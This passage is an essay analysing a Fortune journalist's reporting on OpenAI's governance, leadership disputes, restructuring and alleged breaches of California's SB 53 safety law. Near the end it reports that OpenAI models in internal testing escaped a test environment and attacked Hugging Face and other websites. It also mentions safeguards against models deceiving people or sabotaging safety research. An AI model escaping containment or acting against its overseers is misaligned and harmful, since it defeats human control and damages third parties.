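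Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. His denial, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported it, was general, which makes it difficult to weigh against allegations about particular conversations.

OpenAI's lawyers had hinted at a different motive when they questioned Sutskever in October 2025. They asked about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation associated with the former director Holden Karnofsky, and about Karnofsky's family ties to Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic and the board had discussed a merger on the weekend after the firing, with Anthropic taking over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

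The talks were extremely brief and, on Sutskever's account, began after the vote. They suggest that some directors cared more about the nonprofit's mission than about OpenAI's survival as an independent company, but they do not show that anybody fired Altman to help Anthropic. Sutskever also remembered executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed, and testified at the trial that he had signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement to try to save the company.

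On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft failed as well. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers endorsed the verdict, according to Tolomia (2026). Because the jury based its verdict on the filing deadline, the case did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023.

### Nolan's article on the OpenAI Files

Nolan wrote about some of these disclosures on 20 June 2025, before Sutskever's deposition. Her Fortune article, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), covered a collection of legal complaints, press reports and open letters about OpenAI compiled by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Nolan noted that much of the material was already public. Her article mostly aggregates existing material, though she asked OpenAI for comment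 and received no reply.

Nolan wrote that the firing was initially attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". She did not say who had linked those concerns to safety. The directors' announcement did not mention safety, and the WilmerHale summary, which she did not discuss, ruled out product safety as a cause. Toner's interview and Hagey's book support the phrase if it refers to what Altman told the board about safety, but not if it means a dispute over a dangerous product.

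The article was more useful for collecting senior colleagues' remarks about Altman. Nolan quoted Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic that Murati was not comfortable with Altman "leading us to AGI", and that Sutskever did not think he should have his "finger on the button". Both executives were judging whether he could be trusted with a powerful technology, which goes beyond an ordinary complaint about a manager. However, Nolan did not report having confirmed the remarks herself.

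By the time of his deposition, Sutskever had become less hopeful about finding anyone better. He said that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would probably be good at wielding power, and that choosing that person would be much like choosing between politicians. Fortune's listing of Nolan's articles from 21 October to 7 November 2025, around the time the transcript became public, includes none about his testimony. In that period she covered OpenAI's restructuring, including the 27% stake it gave Microsoft.

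## Nolan's reporting on how OpenAI is governed and led

### Who controls OpenAI now

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose in addition to profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return in 2023.

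In June 2026 the Foundation's board consisted of Altman and seven independent directors, with Taylor as chairman. D'Angelo was the only one who had voted to fire Altman. According to Inside Philanthropy, Altman and nearly all the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. This means that largely the same people run the company's board and supervise it for the nonprofit. By mid-2026 the Foundation was worth about $130 billion but had not found an executive director.

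The terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in 2025 partly address this problem. They required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since joined the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Two other recent appointees, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

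The nonprofit's directors kept the 2023 board's most important power, but in a weaker form. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives them the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but doesn't use the word "sole" for the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes this as a "non-exclusive right to fire", which implies that someone else could remove a director the nonprofit wanted to keep. The nonprofit's powers last only as long as it holds a special class of shares.

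In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could fire Altman themselves. His job is now at the company, so Foundation directors who wanted to fire him would presumably have to persuade the company's board to do it or replace its members. This extra step may matter little while the two boards share so many members.

The 2023 board had to put the mission first in everything, but the company's directors now have to do so only on safety and security, where they may not consider shareholders' financial interests, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. On other matters, they can weigh profit against the mission. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, according to Delaware News (2025).

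OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and can stop the release of a model. The company set it up in May 2024 with Altman as one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to supervise his own safety decisions. He left the committee that September. It now belongs to the Foundation, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's firing in 2023 looks like a counterexample, but the attempt lasted five days and three of the four directors lost their seats over it. That outcome helps to explain why Weissman doubts that a later board would try to impose the nonprofit's values.

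### The restructuring

Nolan (2025) analysed the deal in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, published in Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter on the day OpenAI announced the deal. Nolan argued that Microsoft had won most of what it wanted. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, and it kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

The change Nolan described that matters most for OpenAI's governance concerns AGI. OpenAI alone could previously decide when it had built AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might declare this early to escape their agreement. An independent panel of experts must now verify any such claim, and Microsoft keeps its access even if the panel agrees. Later boards therefore can't use the decision against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as the 2023 board could in principle have done.

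Nolan also wrote that shareholders would have a "potentially more prominent voice" in governance. Her caution seems right. Microsoft's 27% stake does not let it choose OpenAI's directors, since only the Foundation can do that, but Microsoft helped bring Altman back in 2023 without a board seat.

The newsletter mixes announcements with original reporting. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Fortune that Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, "something it was struggling to meet anyway", in return for long-term certainty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the magazine that his office would not oppose the plan in court. He said the office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His office had been investigating OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to Fortune's news report on the deal (2025).

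Nolan gave the critics less space than she gave Microsoft, but she set out their case. Nonprofits and former employees had lobbied both attorneys general to block the deal, arguing that OpenAI was putting products before safety and that money meant for a charitable purpose would go to investors and staff. She called the approval "a blow" to them. But their campaign had already partly succeeded. OpenAI had first planned to make the business fully independent of the nonprofit, and it dropped that plan in May 2025, as Nolan explained that June.

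### Departures and internal critics

In *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, one of her first articles on OpenAI for Fortune, Nolan (2025) reported on 28 January that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left late the previous year after four years at the company. Adler wrote on X that the race to build AGI was "a very risky gamble" and that no laboratory knew how to keep such systems working towards human goals. He mostly criticised the competition between companies and countries, which he said pushes everyone to speed up, rather than Altman or the board.

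In the same article Nolan listed Altman's removal among scandals that "appeared to stem from internal disagreements over AI safety". This is the broadest claim about the firing in her Fortune work, and the evidence does not support it well. Ten months earlier OpenAI had published WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety were not the cause. Nolan hedged with "appeared" but cited nobody. Her wording in the article on the OpenAI Files that June was closer to Toner's account.

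Nolan did more of her own reporting for an article that March about Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI at first withheld that language model in 2019 because it feared misuse. In a new post on safety, the company suggested that this caution had been excessive and came from assuming that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage replied that this assumption had played no part in the decision. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and learned from each one, which the company now described as its newer approach.

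Brundage took part in the discussions about GPT-2, so he could speak with authority about OpenAI's reasons in 2019. He also claimed that the post put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release, so that the company would "just keep shipping" unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". This was his interpretation of the company's intentions, and he had left OpenAI by then.

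Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, asked three outside experts about the argument. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, made the most useful point. He said learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last, but OpenAI's next systems might differ a great deal. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, said the post felt like marketing. Nobody in the article defends OpenAI, which did not respond to Nolan.

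Both articles also quote Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever and left in 2024. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities until they "reached a breaking point". His statement is firsthand evidence of a dispute inside OpenAI about safety, but he was not on the board in 2023 and was explaining his own resignation.

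Many of Nolan's other articles about OpenAI's leaders cover business and politics. In December 2025 she reported Lightcap's view that a "code red" would force the company to focus, according to Fortune's listing. Her colleague Emily Forlini reported his departure in August 2026. According to another listing, Nolan covered Altman's admission in March 2026 that a deal with the Pentagon had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was renegotiating it. In June she and Eva Roytburg reported that OpenAI would at first offer its most powerful model only to customers the Trump administration had approved. None of her articles from 7 April to 19 May 2026, the weeks of Musk's trial against Altman, were about the trial.

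### The first allegation under California's safety law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Fortune (2025).

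The companies decide what goes into their frameworks, so a company could comply by promising little. But it can break the law by ignoring a promise it has made.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, covered the first public accusation on 10 February, made by the Midas Project, one of the two groups behind the OpenAI Files. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main internal system for classifying dangers. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

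OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive test for such independence, so it relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that worked on SB 53, thought the wording was clear. He was not neutral, since he had publicly accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate his organisation, but anyone can compare his reading with the published text.

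OpenAI's concession leaves it in a weaker position than a flat denial would have. As the Midas Project argued, the company could have rewritten the rule before the release if it found the rule unclear. But an ambiguous rule is hard to enforce. A spokesperson for the attorney general would not tell Nolan whether his office was investigating.

Fortune changed the article the same day, moving OpenAI's denial higher and rewriting the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. These changes improved the article, because the only party alleging a breach was an advocacy group.

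### The September 2026 allegation

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second accusation from the Midas Project on 14 September. The group alleged at least three violations that year, this time under a different document. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and give it a tier from one to three for each:

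- attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the system.

The tier determines which precautions OpenAI has to take. Nolan and Forlini reported that the company had published no tiers for any major model since May, including a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. These models' safety reports had no sections for the four categories and did not mention the tiers.

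The reporters stated this in their own voice, and it is the best-supported part of the article because the documents are public. Whether the omission broke the law is less certain. The missing tiers show that OpenAI did not publish the assessments, but the company could have done them privately. The question would then be whether the framework or the law required it to publish the results. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

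OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. In effect, OpenAI was claiming that the older assessments were enough. Those assessments were substantive, since OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk, the highest possible rating.

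But the Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI's answer could cover some of the missing tiers but not the one for loss of control. OpenAI does not address the gap in its quoted statements. The gap was also awkward because the company had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment. On the day the article appeared, Altman called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating an international slowdown.

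Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity. Even three maximum fines would be small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, so a finding that OpenAI had broken its own rules would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

### Disclosure and the state's lawsuit

In the July incident, OpenAI models still in internal testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, KQED noted, but *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, cites Politico reporting that this one fell outside the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI made the incident public itself and later asked California for a stronger law.

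Nolan's September articles make OpenAI look less forthcoming. On 7 September she reported in Fortune on another case, involving a German website, under a headline that ended "OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks." Two days later she reported that researchers had found at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had reached. On 24 September she and Jeremy Kahn covered an outside report that revealed further cases. A company can disclose one incident promptly and still leave outsiders to discover others, so the public cannot tell from the first disclosure how many more there are.

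The 2023 board had faced a similar problem when it depended on Altman for information about safety reviews. The Foundation's safety committee has more formal authority, and its remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the new system met its "most significant test yet" nine months after the restructuring, apparently referring to the July incident. The committee's best-known power, which is over releases, would have been of little use because OpenAI had not released the models. To prevent the attack, its members would have needed to know about weaknesses in the testing while it was going on.

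On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. Bonta's suit also names the Foundation, the nonprofit whose control he had helped to preserve a year earlier. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it "ignored or missed signs" that they had escaped. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

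These are allegations that no court has ruled on, and they don't confirm the Midas Project's claim. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's heading does not cite SB 53. But both disputes concern whether OpenAI's public statements about safety matched its conduct. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarised part of the state's case as an accusation of "deceptive safety claims".

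### Effective altruism and the White House pledge

Nolan and Forlini published *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump’s AI villain* on 23 September 2026, according to Fortune. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Some of Altman's supporters blamed the movement for the directors' decision to fire him. Open Philanthropy, whose links to Toner came up in Sutskever's deposition, is one of the movement's main funders.

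Trump's hostility to the movement in 2026 is not evidence of what the directors were thinking three years earlier. A director's ties to it might explain why she took AI risk seriously, but not why Sutskever, who complained mostly about Altman's management, voted to fire Altman.

Nolan's 1 October article, *AI’s biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*, covered a lunch there at which leading AI companies made a joint commitment on their responsibilities. Brockman was among the executives in the story. Under SB 53, California can seek a fine if a developer ignores its published framework, whereas a voluntary pledge leaves enforcement to the companies that made it.

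OpenAI had earlier made a voluntary commitment to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but about six people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never did. Nolan repeated their account in her article on Brundage, though Fortune had obtained it before she joined the magazine.
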